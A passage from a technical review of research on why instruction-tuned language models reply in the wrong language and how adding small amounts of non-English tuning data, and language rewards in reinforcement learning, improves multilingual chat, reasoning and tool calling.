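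responses with no wrong line and no stray word ÷ responses with no wrong line

For languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic or Japanese, the program looks for English dictionary words. For languages in Latin script, it looks only for foreign characters, so it would miss an English word in a German answer. The two rates also have to be read together, because a model that gave one answer in Arabic and 99 in English would have a line-level rate of 1 percent but could still have a perfect word-level rate.

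The line-level results show how widely models differed in 2024. The averages for requests in the target language include English.

| Tuned model | Request in the target language (%) | English request for another language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R+, August 2024 | 99.3 | 95.4 |
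| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

Llama 2 does far worse here than in Chirkova and Nikoulina's tests, but much of the difference comes from the choice of languages. In the three languages Chirkova and Nikoulina tested, Meta's tuned Llama 2 passed 91 percent of the time in Portuguese, 89 percent in Russian and 88 percent in French. It passed 10.5 percent of the time in Chinese, 7 percent in Japanese, 1 percent in Hindi and never in Korean, so their good result may not extend to languages like these. The amount of pretraining text cannot fully explain the gaps between languages, since Llama 2 was pretrained on about as much German as French but passed only 59 percent of the time in German.

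### How English tuning causes it

The base models did not have this problem. Marchisio and colleagues compared each model before and after tuning in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. Llama 2 fell from 98.5 to 6.0 percent, and Llama 3 fell from 94.7 to 12.1 percent. Command R, which had more multilingual tuning, rose from 85.9 to 99.6 percent.

A base model can pass this test without answering the user, because it only continues the user's text, and Korean text usually continues in Korean. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer instead, but English examples, like those used for InstructGPT, don't show whether to answer in English or in the user's language.

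Meta's models were tuned in several stages, so they cannot show which part of the tuning was responsible. Marchisio and colleagues therefore tuned the Command R base model themselves, once on English data and once on a mix that was 90 percent English.

| Command R base model | Request in the target language (%) | English request for another language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 86.2 | 1.1 |
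| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| The same, then English preference training | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Instruction tuning with 10 percent other languages | 98.3 | 78.2 |
| The same, then preference training with 50 percent other languages | 98.9 | 89.4 |

English tuning made the model worse on average at staying in the user's language, but far less than the Llama results would suggest. Arabic fell from 95 to 54 percent and Korean from 94 to 67, but Italian rose from 74 to 96 and Indonesian from 72 to 89. The untuned model often translated a request instead of answering it, which may be why some languages started so low. In those languages, the gain from learning to answer could have outweighed the added tendency to reply in English.

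The right-hand column shows how well the models obey "Reply in French" at the end of an English prompt. This requires following an English instruction, which a model can learn to do from English examples, and the added languages made no difference to the instruction-tuned model's performance. Chirkova and Nikoulina's model did much worse, so the base model or the tuning data must matter too.

Stray words partly have a different cause, which is the way models choose their words. At each step a model gives every possible token a score z, and the probability of token i is

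exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the *temperature*. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Most systems then discard the unlikely tokens and draw at random from the rest. Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has written "the quick brown" and might continue with "fox", "dog", "cube" or the Chinese word for fox. At a temperature of 1 the Chinese word has a 16 percent chance. At 0.5 the system discards it before drawing.

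They looked for such moments in 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine switches into English. At those points the model was choosing among 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The sample is tiny, but changing the temperature had the expected effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 cut the word-level pass rate from 96.3 to 86.5 percent, and in Japanese from 93.9 to 74.5 percent.

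The line-level rate fell only from 98.6 to 96.8 percent. Sampling can put an English word into a Japanese sentence by chance, but that does not explain why Llama 2 failed every Korean prompt. Those tests used a temperature of 0.3, at which a model mostly outputs its most probable tokens, and after Llama 2's tuning those were evidently English.

### What reduces it

Adding other languages to the tuning data is the most effective remedy. The 10 percent in the Command R experiment came mostly from machine translations and nearly eliminated wrong lines. Separate studies by Kew and colleagues and by Shaham and colleagues found that much less can be enough.

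Stray words became more common after multilingual instruction tuning, and the word-level pass rate fell from 98.7 percent to 95.5 percent. Preference training lowered the rate further, whether or not the data included other languages. With English data only, it ended at 90.9 percent.

A developer who cannot retrain a model can put worked examples in the prompt. One example raised the Command R base model's pass rate from 86 to 94 percent, and five raised it to 99, even though the examples were not in the language being tested. With the finished Command R, one example cut the pass rate for requests in the target language from 98.6 to 68.3 percent, and the rate for English requests fell to 5.5 percent, probably because the model copied the example's language. When an English prompt asked for another language, however, one example raised the rate from 68 to 83 percent.

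The wording of such prompts also matters. Command R complied about 86 percent of the time when "Reply in French" stood alone at the start or end, and 69 percent when the request was part of a sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Every model did worse on complex prompts. On English prompts asking for another language, GPT-4o passed about 97 percent of the time when the prompts were simpler and 82 percent when they were complex. Prompt length made no consistent difference.

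### Later measurements and newer models

*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) introduces an alternative measure, *Language Confusion Entropy*, which is based on how a model's output is distributed over languages and gives extra weight to the rare ones. The paper reports that models confuse languages more when these are close in meaning-based measures of similarity, and that low-resource languages show less confusion. The second finding seems to conflict with Llama 2's record in Hindi, but entropy and pass rates measure different things. A model that answered everything in English would have a low pass rate in other languages, but its ordinary entropy would be zero because all its output would be in one language.

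*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) tested smaller models on the original benchmark. Llama 3 8B, which had no multilingual instruction tuning, often switched languages from one line to the next, mostly into English, so the problem is not limited to the 70-billion-parameter versions.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest that Marchisio and colleagues tested came out in August 2024, so their figures are not current rates. The best models were already near the benchmark's ceiling for requests written in the target language, and some of their remaining failures may be fastText errors. Indonesian was the worst language for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and all four Command models, possibly because fastText confuses it with Malay, a close relative. Plain wrong-language answers in major languages are therefore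 probably rare in the leading models of 2026. Failures were more common when a complicated English prompt asked for an answer in another language. The benchmark also leaves out low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and it checks only about the first 100 tokens of each answer, so it would miss a model that starts in Korean and later switches to English.

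## How few non-English examples are enough

English tuning data does not show a model which language to reply in, but adding a modest share of examples in other languages mostly fixes this. Marchisio and colleagues used 10 percent. Others have used much less, and one team got a clear improvement from 40 non-English examples in a set of 4,640.

Researchers can test how few non-English examples are enough by replacing some of the English examples or by adding to them. Replacement keeps the total fixed, so an improvement in Hindi has to come from the change of language, and the experiment also shows how much performance in English drops. Adding is closer to what a developer with plenty of English data would do, but the model trained on more languages is then also trained on more data. The main evidence that very few examples are enough comes from replacement experiments, while most of the doubts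 come from later studies that added data.

### Forty examples in PaLM 2

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tuned PaLM 2-S, from a family of models that Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. Their tuning set combined the 1,000 examples of LIMA with 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a collection of chat conversations. They machine-translated all of it into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. This let them change an example's language while keeping its content.

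Their score for a language compares two models. One is a reference model, tuned on all 4,640 examples in that language. The other is the model under test. An LLM judge (a larger, instruction-tuned PaLM 2) sees both models' responses to 617 instructions in the language, in both orders, and a model wins only if the judge picks it both times. If the judge changes its mind, the result is a tie. The score is

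100 × (wins + ½ · ties) / 617

A score of 50 means the model does as well as one tuned entirely in the target language. A score of 30 could mean it won 30 percent of the comparisons and lost the rest, or tied 60 percent and lost 40. Each language has its own reference model, so a model that scores 45 in both Swahili and Spanish may not answer equally well in both. Native speakers checked the reference models in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew and found them strong. In these four languages, the judge agreed with people 75 to 80 percent of the time, a few points less than people agreed with each other.

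Tuning on any one of the 12 languages improved instruction-following in the others. English gave the best average, and Italian and Spanish also did well. Hindi gave the lowest average, but the Hindi-tuned model still scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages. The amount of pretraining text in a language correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well it worked as a source. Similarity between languages didn't predict transfer well either. In a separate test on seven Slavic languages, Croatian and Czech transferred to Russian better than Serbian did, even though only Serbian shares Russian's Cyrillic script.

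Shaham and colleagues then replaced 1 percent of the English set with 40 examples spread over the 11 other languages, or three to four per language. Scores in those languages rose substantially. At the other extreme, they divided the whole set evenly among the 12 languages, which left fewer than 400 examples for each. This model matched or beat the reference model in eight of the 12 languages, though it had only a twelfth as much data in each. Performance in English fell as the share of English examples shrank.

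Shaham and colleagues repeated the experiment with only Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili alongside English, and tested the other six languages separately. More surprisingly, replacing 1 percent of the English data with examples in those five languages also made the model better at following instructions in the six it had not been tuned on, which included Hebrew and Chinese.

To see how many languages this takes, they split the same budget evenly among one to six languages. The average score in the six untuned languages rose with each added language up to four, where it reached almost 50, then levelled off.

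Four may not be a meaningful threshold, however. Shaham and colleagues added the languages in three different orders, one starting with Finnish, one with Swahili and one with Italian. By the fourth language, every set contained both English and Italian, two of the best languages to tune on, so some of the rise may reflect which languages were added rather than how many. Another of their experiments suggests that the number matters too. They divided the 12 languages into random pairs, tuned a model on equal amounts of data from each language in a pair, and tested it on the other ten languages. Tuning on two languages generally transferred better than tuning on one.

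### A second language in Llama 2

PaLM 2 had seen a great deal of multilingual text, so its results might not apply to English-centric models. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, ran a similar experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They kept the tuning set at 3,200 conversations, starting with English only and then replacing 200 English conversations at a time with 200 in a new language. An LLM judge rated the responses, and any response in the wrong language got the lowest score.

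The English-only model did poorly in other languages. Adding a second language greatly improved its performance, and the gains levelled off at three languages, when 400 of the 3,200 conversations were not in English. Kew and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Falcon 7B and Llama 3 8B. They concluded that two or three languages are necessary and sufficient for effective transfer.

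A few examples are enough only for languages the base model already knows reasonably well. In low-resource languages, the tuned models produced fluent nonsense. A few hundred Spanish conversations can make a model more likely to reply in a rare language, but they can't supply the vocabulary and facts that pretraining left out. Kew and colleagues name the amount of pretraining text in the target language as the limiting factor. They also found that multilingual tuning helped most in open-ended tasks such as chat and less in classification.

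### Equal budgets in nine languages

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, asked how a developer who wants to support several languages should spend a fixed amount of computing. They took Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by a language model, and machine-translated it into Bulgarian, Czech, Chinese, German, Finnish, French, Russian and Spanish. They then compared four options:

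| Option | Training examples | Cost, in runs of 52,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | 52,000 per model | 9 |
| One model trained on everything | 468,000 | 9 |
| One model trained on English only | 52,000 | 1 |
| One model trained on a random sample of all nine languages | 52,000 | 1 |

Comparing the two low-budget options is another replacement experiment, but with far more than a few examples in other languages. The mixed sample contains only about 5,800 English examples.

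The test had 50 prompts, translated by native speakers, in each of eight languages, six of which were in the tuning data. GPT-3.5 scored each response from 1 to 3, and Chen and colleagues changed the score to 0 if the response was in the wrong language. The mixed sample was much more reliable than English alone. English-tuned models got reasonable scores in Spanish and French but very low ones in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The one exception was BLOOM, whose pretraining text included a lot of Chinese. When Chen and colleagues tuned all its weights, the English-only version was not far behind in Chinese.

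Training on all 468,000 examples gave slightly better results still in the six tuned languages tested. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the tuning data, the small mixed sample did better than the full set. Based on this, Chen and colleagues warn that a model may overfit to the languages in its tuning set, much as other models overfit to English.

With LoRA, one multilingual model usually beat separate models for each language. Human raters compared the two versions of four base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, in English, Spanish, Bulgarian and Chinese, and gave the multilingual version the higher total in 13 of the 16 cases. With full tuning, though, the separate models were generally better at the smallest sizes tested and at 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise.

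### Is a second language necessary?

Kew and colleagues say that a second language is necessary, but Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned the same base model on English alone and mostly got answers in the right language. Shaham and colleagues also had no trouble getting replies in the right language. The table compares English-only runs from the four studies. The numbers of passes over the data are rough estimates from batch sizes and training steps.

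| Base model | English examples | Method and learning rate | Passes over the data | Replies in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S (Shaham) | 4,640 | 10⁻⁵ | Up to about 55 | Nearly always |
| Llama 2 7B (Kew) | 3,200 | LoRA, 10⁻⁵ | About 40 | Often not |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B (Chirkova) | 15,000 | All weights, 10⁻⁵ | Probably 10 or fewer | Mostly |
| Llama 2 13B (Chirkova) | 15,000 | LoRA, 10⁻⁴ | Probably 10 or fewer | Mostly |
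| Llama 2 13B (Chirkova) | 1,000 | All weights, three rates tried | Several times more | Often not |
| BLOOM and Pythia (Chen) | 52,000 | LoRA, 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Up to 5 | Often not |

Shaham and colleagues attribute PaLM 2's good behaviour to its multilingual pretraining. That could explain why it differs from Llama 2, but not why Llama 2 behaved differently in two laboratories. Multilingual pretraining also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since BLOOM had plenty of it and still often replied in the wrong language after English-only tuning with LoRA.

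LoRA doesn't fully explain why models answer in English either. Human raters found that Chirkova and Nikoulina's LoRA model used the right language as often as their fully tuned one. The learning rate probably matters in Chen and colleagues' case, because theirs was three times the rate Chirkova and Nikoulina chose for LoRA, and high rates can push a model towards English. But Kew and colleagues used a tenth of Chirkova and Nikoulina's rate. At low rates, Chirkova and Nikoulina saw irrelevant answers, which is a different fault from answering in English.

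The most plausible explanation for the two Llama 2 studies' different results is how often the model saw the same English examples. Kew and colleagues made about 40 passes over a small set, while Chirkova and Nikoulina made far fewer passes over a set nearly five times as large. Chirkova and Nikoulina's 1,000-example run failed, which fits the idea that repetition teaches a model to write English whatever the request. But cutting the data changed both the number of examples and the number of passes, and none of these studies varied the passes alone, so this explanation is untested. PaLM 2 is also a counterexample unless its pretraining protected it.

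The choice of test languages may also explain part of the conflict. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 English examples, at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁵. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and responses in the wrong language automatically got a 1.

| Language of the request | Average rating after English-only tuning |
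|---|---|
| English | 4.05 |
| Spanish | 3.38 |
| French | 3.13 |
| Portuguese | 2.70 |
| Chinese | 2.21 |
| Japanese | 1.71 |
| Korean | 1.54 |
| Arabic | 1.44 |

Researchers who tested this model only in Spanish and French would judge that English-only tuning works tolerably well, but they would judge that it fails if they tested Korean and Arabic instead. Chirkova and Nikoulina tested French, Portuguese and Russian, while Kew and colleagues tested a wider range that included low-resource languages.

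A second language was necessary for good results in Kew and colleagues' setup, but "necessary" is too strong as a general claim. Adding one is still an easy precaution in any setup that nobody has tested in the languages users will write in.

### What a few examples can teach

Three or four examples are too few to teach a model much Hindi, so they are more likely to change how it uses the Hindi it already has. The most obvious change would be in which language it replies in. A single Spanish answer to a Spanish request contradicts the rule "answer in English" but still fits "answer in English unless the request is in Spanish". Each further language adds another exception and makes this kind of rule less natural, which may be why the gains in Llama 2 level off so early. Kew and colleagues similarly suggest that the added languages teach the model to reply in the language of the input.

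Chen and colleagues' scores support this. They compared each model's scores before and after checking the language of its replies. English-tuned models lost by far the most points, which means GPT-3.5 had scored many of their answers highly even though they were in the wrong language. In one case, a user asked in Chinese for help planning a wedding, the model offered help in English, and GPT-3.5 gave it full marks. These models had learned to answer Chinese requests helpfully but not to reply in Chinese. The evidence is imperfect, because a judge that fails to apply instructions about language may also give English answers scores that are too high.

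A cleaner test is to compare only answers in the right language. Chirkova and Nikoulina scored helpfulness this way and found that adding translated examples made the model reply in the right language more often, but did not make its answers more helpful. So for Llama 2, a little multilingual data seems to teach mainly which language to reply in.

PaLM 2's improvement is harder to explain. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 responses from models tuned in a single language other than the one they were answering in, and 239 were in the right language. The 40 examples had almost no wrong-language responses to fix, yet they still raised the scores. Only about 20 of the 240 responses would have come from the English-tuned model, so the check could have missed an occasional problem with that model, but not a common one. The extra examples must have improved something other than the choice of language,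 perhaps how natural or complete the answers were. The score measures only overall preference, so it can't show which of these improved.

### Adding languages to a larger set

Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, object that getting a model to reply in many languages is not the same as getting the best performance in each. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM 52 times. The first run used English only, the second added Chinese, and each later run added one more language in alphabetical order. They added a full translated set of instructions for each new language, so the data grew with the number of languages.

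Ji and Chen tested the models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. On two of them, one about cause and effect and one about story endings, average accuracy kept rising well beyond three or four languages, though with diminishing returns. On the third, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the trend was weak. Accuracy on all three dropped suddenly when Korean was added to the training data, and Ji and Chen found nothing wrong with that training run.

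The averages hide large differences between languages. Adding Estonian, Italian or Thai to the tuning data usually improved accuracy in that language immediately. Adding Turkish did not improve accuracy in Turkish, which had already risen through transfer from other languages. Haitian Creole and Basque were in BLOOM's pretraining text but never in the tuning data. Tuning improved accuracy in both, but adding more languages helped little further. Quechua was in neither the pretraining text nor the tuning data, and its accuracy stayed close to the untuned model's throughout. On the pronoun test, tuning only on English gave the best results of any tuning mix in both English and Chinese, though tuning lowered accuracy in Chinese compared with the untuned model.

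Ji and Chen also found that related languages helped more. For Swahili story endings, accuracy correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how many genetically related languages were in the mix, compared with 0.56 for the number of languages. This seems to conflict with the Slavic test in PaLM 2, but the designs are very different. Ji and Chen's measure adds up similarity over all the languages in the mix, so it can only grow as they add more. They also added languages only in alphabetical order, so the positions of a few languages in the alphabet could produce a high correlation by chance.

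Their results show that some kinds of performance may not peak at three or four languages. This does not contradict the claim that a handful of languages is enough for a chat model to reply properly, because multiple-choice tests do not measure whether a model writes in the user's language, which is the behaviour that a few examples seem to change most.

Shimabucoro and colleagues tested free-form answers. They kept the English data fixed at 10,000 examples and added between 100 and 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They then tested these languages and Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which had no tuning examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Aya 23, a more multilingual model from Cohere. The table averages their ratings for the four added languages and the three others.

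| Base model | Languages tested | 0 added | 200 added | 400 added | 5,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 7B | In the tuning data | 3.62 | 3.74 | 3.90 | 3.81 |
| Aya 7B | Not in the tuning data | 3.49 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | In the tuning data | 2.61 | 3.09 | 2.82 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not in the tuning data | 1.89 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| Aya 35B | In the tuning data | 4.21 | 4.32 | 4.25 | 4.24 |
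| Aya 35B | Not in the tuning data | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 4.30 |

The first few hundred examples per language produce most of the improvement, and languages absent from the tuning data improve too. This broadly supports the earlier findings, although 400 examples in each of four languages is 1,600 in total, far more than 40. Shimabucoro and colleagues' estimate that Aya 7B plateaus at about 400 is also imprecise. They trained Aya 7B on English alone for three different comparisons, and its average rating over all eight languages was 3.64, 3.71 and 3.74. Ratings can therefore differ by about 0.1 even when the training languages are the same.

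Even at the plateau, with 5,000 examples per language, Llama 3.1 averaged only 2.35 in Japanese and 1.71 in Arabic, compared with 4.05 in English. Five thousand Japanese conversations should be more than enough to teach a model to answer Japanese prompts in Japanese, so the remaining gap in Japanese probably has more to do with the quality of the answers. The gap between tuned and untuned languages also stayed roughly constant in the smaller models. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that this may be a limit of cross-lingual transfer.

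The 35-billion-parameter Aya gained little from other languages because it was already good after English-only tuning. It gained more when its tuning data mixed general instructions with summarisation and mathematics. With this mix, its average rating for general instructions rose from 4.06 after English-only tuning to 4.28 with 1,500 examples per added language. Its rating in Chinese rose from 3.19 to 3.88. A large model can therefore still benefit from other languages when it has to learn several tasks at once, which is how developers usually train assistants.

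The task also affects how much data is useful. Aya 7B kept improving at mathematics up to about 5,000 examples per language, roughly 13 times the number at which its performance on general instructions and summarisation levelled off. It had more room to improve at multilingual mathematics, which started much further behind English than the other tasks did.

The choice of added languages can matter more than the number of examples. Shimabucoro and colleagues tuned Aya 7B on English plus either Spanish and French or Japanese and Chinese. With 5,000 examples in each added language, both versions averaged 4.02 in Spanish, French and Portuguese. In Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, the version with Japanese and Chinese data averaged 3.63. The version with Spanish and French data averaged 3.33 in those languages, slightly below the model tuned on English alone. A developer with a small budget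 for multilingual data would probably do better to spend it on languages in other scripts than on French and Spanish, where English-only tuning already works fairly well.

Larger multilingual sets can still help. *Multi-SFT* (2026) compares a mostly multilingual tuning set with the same source datasets in their original English, across nine models. The multilingual version did better on multilingual benchmarks for seven models, while the English version did better on English benchmarks, also for seven, but mostly by small margins.

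## English-only training for reasoning and tool use

Mathematics problems and tool calls have answers that a program can check, so researchers can measure transfer on them without an LLM judge. As with chat, training on English alone improves performance in other languages, and adding a second language usually improves it further. Part of this further gain depends on which language the model reasons in.

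### Adding one language to English

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, used 220 supervised training runs to test how the number of training languages affects reasoning and tool use. They trained five base models on 22 language mixtures each, separately for mathematics and for API calls. Three of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family (0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters) and two were from Google's Gemma-3 family (1 and 4 billion).

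For mathematics, each language in a mixture contributed 10,000 word problems with worked solutions. The test was MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems that people had translated from English. For tool use, the model had to write API calls, which are lines of code that tell another program what to do. It was given a user's request and a list of functions, and had to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. Dhaliwal and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate an English dataset of such calls, which gave them 3,174 training examples per language. The 399 test examples used functions that did not appear in training, and a call counted as correct only if the function, the argument names and every value matched exactly.

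They tested the models in the five core languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili) and in Telugu, which was in none of the training mixtures. The table compares training on English alone with training on English plus one of the other four core languages.

| Language of the test | Bilingual training did better (% of cases) | Median gain, API calls (points) | Median gain, mathematics (points) |
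|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 87.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Another non-English language | 74.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| English | 75.0 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The first column of figures counts a win by any margin, and some margins were tiny. The median gain in mathematics was 1.6 points, or four problems out of 250. Still, it is striking that adding a second language usually helped in English too. In Shaham and colleagues' experiments, performance in English got worse as other languages replaced English data, but here the amount of English data stayed the same.

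Adding more languages, up to ten, mostly continued to help in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, while performance in the high-resource languages levelled off. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, which got slightly worse at API calls after four or five languages.

Dhaliwal and colleagues also tested whether a wide mix of languages can make up for leaving out the one users need. They compared training on nine languages that excluded the test language with training on English plus the test language. On the larger model in each family, the nine-language mix did at least as well in every Spanish and Japanese comparison. It also did as well in English, with no English training data. In Bengali and Swahili it never did significantly better, and it matched the other mix in only 62.5 percent of comparisons. A developer who needs a model to work well in Swahili should therefore still train it on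 some Swahili data.

### What the parallel data controls

Adding a language in this experiment also adds examples. An English-only mathematics run had 10,000 examples, a bilingual run 20,000 and a ten-language run 100,000. The added examples were translations of the same problems, so neither new problems nor a loss of English data can explain the gains.

Some of the apparent benefit of a second language could come from longer training. A bilingual run trains on each problem twice as often, once in each language, and updates the model twice as many times. Every run lasted up to six passes over its data, with 512 examples per update, so the API-call runs had about 35 updates in English alone and 350 in ten languages. Dhaliwal and colleagues considered six passes enough for every run to converge, but 35 updates could have been too few. An English-only run with a paraphrase of every problem would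 have tested whether the extra training mattered.

The method for choosing which version of each model to keep may also have favoured bilingual training. The version kept was the one with the best validation accuracy, averaged over the languages in the model's training mixture. Spanish performance therefore influenced the choice for the model trained on English and Spanish, but not for the English-only model.

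They also fitted a regression to all the results. Having the test language in the mixture added about 9 percentage points, and going from one training language to ten added about 3.6 more. But the number of examples rose with the number of languages, so the regression cannot separate their effects either.

### Tool calls in the wrong language

With exact matching, a tool call can also fail solely because an argument is in the wrong language. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks in Spanish to add gluten-free bread to an order. The model picks the right function but enters "gluten-free bread" where the shop's system requires "pan sin gluten".

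On a harder set of Spanish requests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct chose the right function and supplied all the arguments 95 percent of the time, but used the right language for the values only 46 percent of the time. The low rate overstates how common the problem is, because the set was limited to requests where the language of the values mattered or where the untrained model had already failed. Training on Spanish alone raised the average rate in Italian, Dutch and French from 46 percent to 58 percent. Supervised training and reinforcement learning did equally well on that average. Keeping to the user's language therefore transfers to other languages, but only partly.

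Some of the 9-point gain on API calls that Dhaliwal and colleagues found for the added language may come from learning which language to use for argument values. Their translated dataset puts these values in the user's language where appropriate, which a model trained only on English calls has never had to do. An exact-match score does not show whether the second language improved the choice of function or only the language of the values.

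Other work on tool use also finds partial transfer. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on English improved its choice of tools for non-English requests a little over half as much as training on all the languages did, though the multilingual training set was also larger. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on a set of Arabic models, found that training on tool calls in either English or Arabic carried over to the other. Adding Arabic examples to the English ones notably helped in cases where the model should not call a tool.

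### Reinforcement learning on a thousand problems

When a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning no longer needs a reward model. Most recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward R_i. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

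A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with only 1,000 English problems, then added translations of those problems in up to seven languages. A correct final answer earned most of the reward, while formatting and answering in the language of the question each earned a tenth. They tested the models on 500 problems in 11 languages, with an instruction to answer in the language of the question. Japanese, Swahili and Telugu were never in the training data. The table shows the percentage correct.

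| Training data | English | Average of ten other languages | Japanese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 48.5 | 52.4 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| English | 79.2 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 19.4 | 27.4 |
| English and Russian | 78.4 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 |
| English and seven others | 76.6 | 57.8 | 63.4 | 33.8 | 38.2 |

English-only training with GRPO gained 4.4 points in English and an average of 3.2 in other languages, nearly three quarters as much. Yang and colleagues' index puts transfer at 1.16, where 1 means full transfer, because it divides each gain by the starting score, which makes a small gain look large in a language that started low. By either measure, GRPO transferred better than supervised training on the same 1,000 problems, which gained 2 points in English and nothing on average in other languages. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, supervised training cut the average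 score from 27.4 to 22.1.

Adding Russian made the largest single difference, and adding Bengali, German or Chinese instead worked about as well. Swahili accuracy had nearly doubled by the time seven languages other than Swahili were added. English accuracy fell slightly, unlike in Dhaliwal and colleagues' bilingual runs, but the drop from 79.2 to 76.6 amounts to only 13 problems.

Yang and colleagues also ran a control that the 220 supervised runs lacked, comparing the effect of adding 1,000 Russian translations with that of adding 1,000 new English problems. The extra English raised average accuracy over all 11 languages from 54.2 to 55.8 percent, and the Russian raised it to 57.9 percent. Having more data therefore explains a good part of the gain, but not all of it. Russian translations of the same problems also worked better than different problems in Russian, by about one point on average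 over four benchmarks.

One test removed the instruction to answer in the language of the question. The English-trained model then used the wrong language 76 percent of the time, and its accuracy rose from 54.2 to 57.8 percent. The model trained on English and Russian kept to the user's language and scored 58.4 percent, so its lead shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6. The Russian data therefore seems to have mostly improved the model's ability to reason in the user's language, and to have done little for its mathematical ability.

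### Drifting into English

A program that checks only the final answer rewards a correct solution in any language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports an experiment in which GRPO training on Ukrainian arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 54 to 71 percent but cut the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning from 83 to 0.3 percent. The model got more answers right when it happened to reason in English, so training made English more likely. Adding a reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented nearly all of this shift but lowered accuracy somewhat.

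The drift depends on the model and on how hard the problems are. A small Qwen model trained on easy problems in Korean kept 94 percent of its words in Korean, but when training also included harder problems, the share was only 14.5 percent.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same problems in English, Chinese or German. Average accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual math benchmark, was 62.7 percent after English training, 66.0 percent after Chinese and 71.5 percent after German. With supervised training, the choice of language made almost no difference to MGSM accuracy.

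German training pushed the model into a language it reasons better in, usually English judging by the printed example, so its higher scores don't show that German is a better language for learning mathematics. On a harder test, the German-trained model answered none of the German questions in German and only 5 percent of the Chinese questions in Chinese. The English-trained model, without this pressure to switch, answered 96 percent of the German questions in German and 89 percent of the Chinese questions in Chinese. When Huang and colleagues used instructions and a reward to keep the German-trained model in the user's language, its average on the harder test fell from 61.4 to 52.0 percent, below the English-trained model's 55.7. They also suggest that German's grammatical complexity may help, but they didn't test this.

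### Eleven training languages compared

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by rewarding models for reasoning in a particular language. They trained nine Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models of up to 8 billion parameters on automatically generated puzzles, either in one of 11 languages or in all 11 together. A model earned a bonus for a correct answer if it reasoned in English or, in separate runs, in the language of the question.

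The table shows results with the English bonus, on new examples of the puzzles used in training. The figures are gains in percentage points, averaged over the nine models.

| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the best other language | Trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 25.6 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 27.5 |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 24.6 (Chinese) | 26.8 |
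| Bengali | 22.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 30.7 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 32.2 |

Training in English raised scores by 25.9 points in English and by an average of 21.2 points in the ten other training languages. That average is about four fifths of the gain in English, and three quarters of what training in each of those languages would have given. The models reasoned mostly in English throughout, so the main ability that had to carry over was working from a question in another language.

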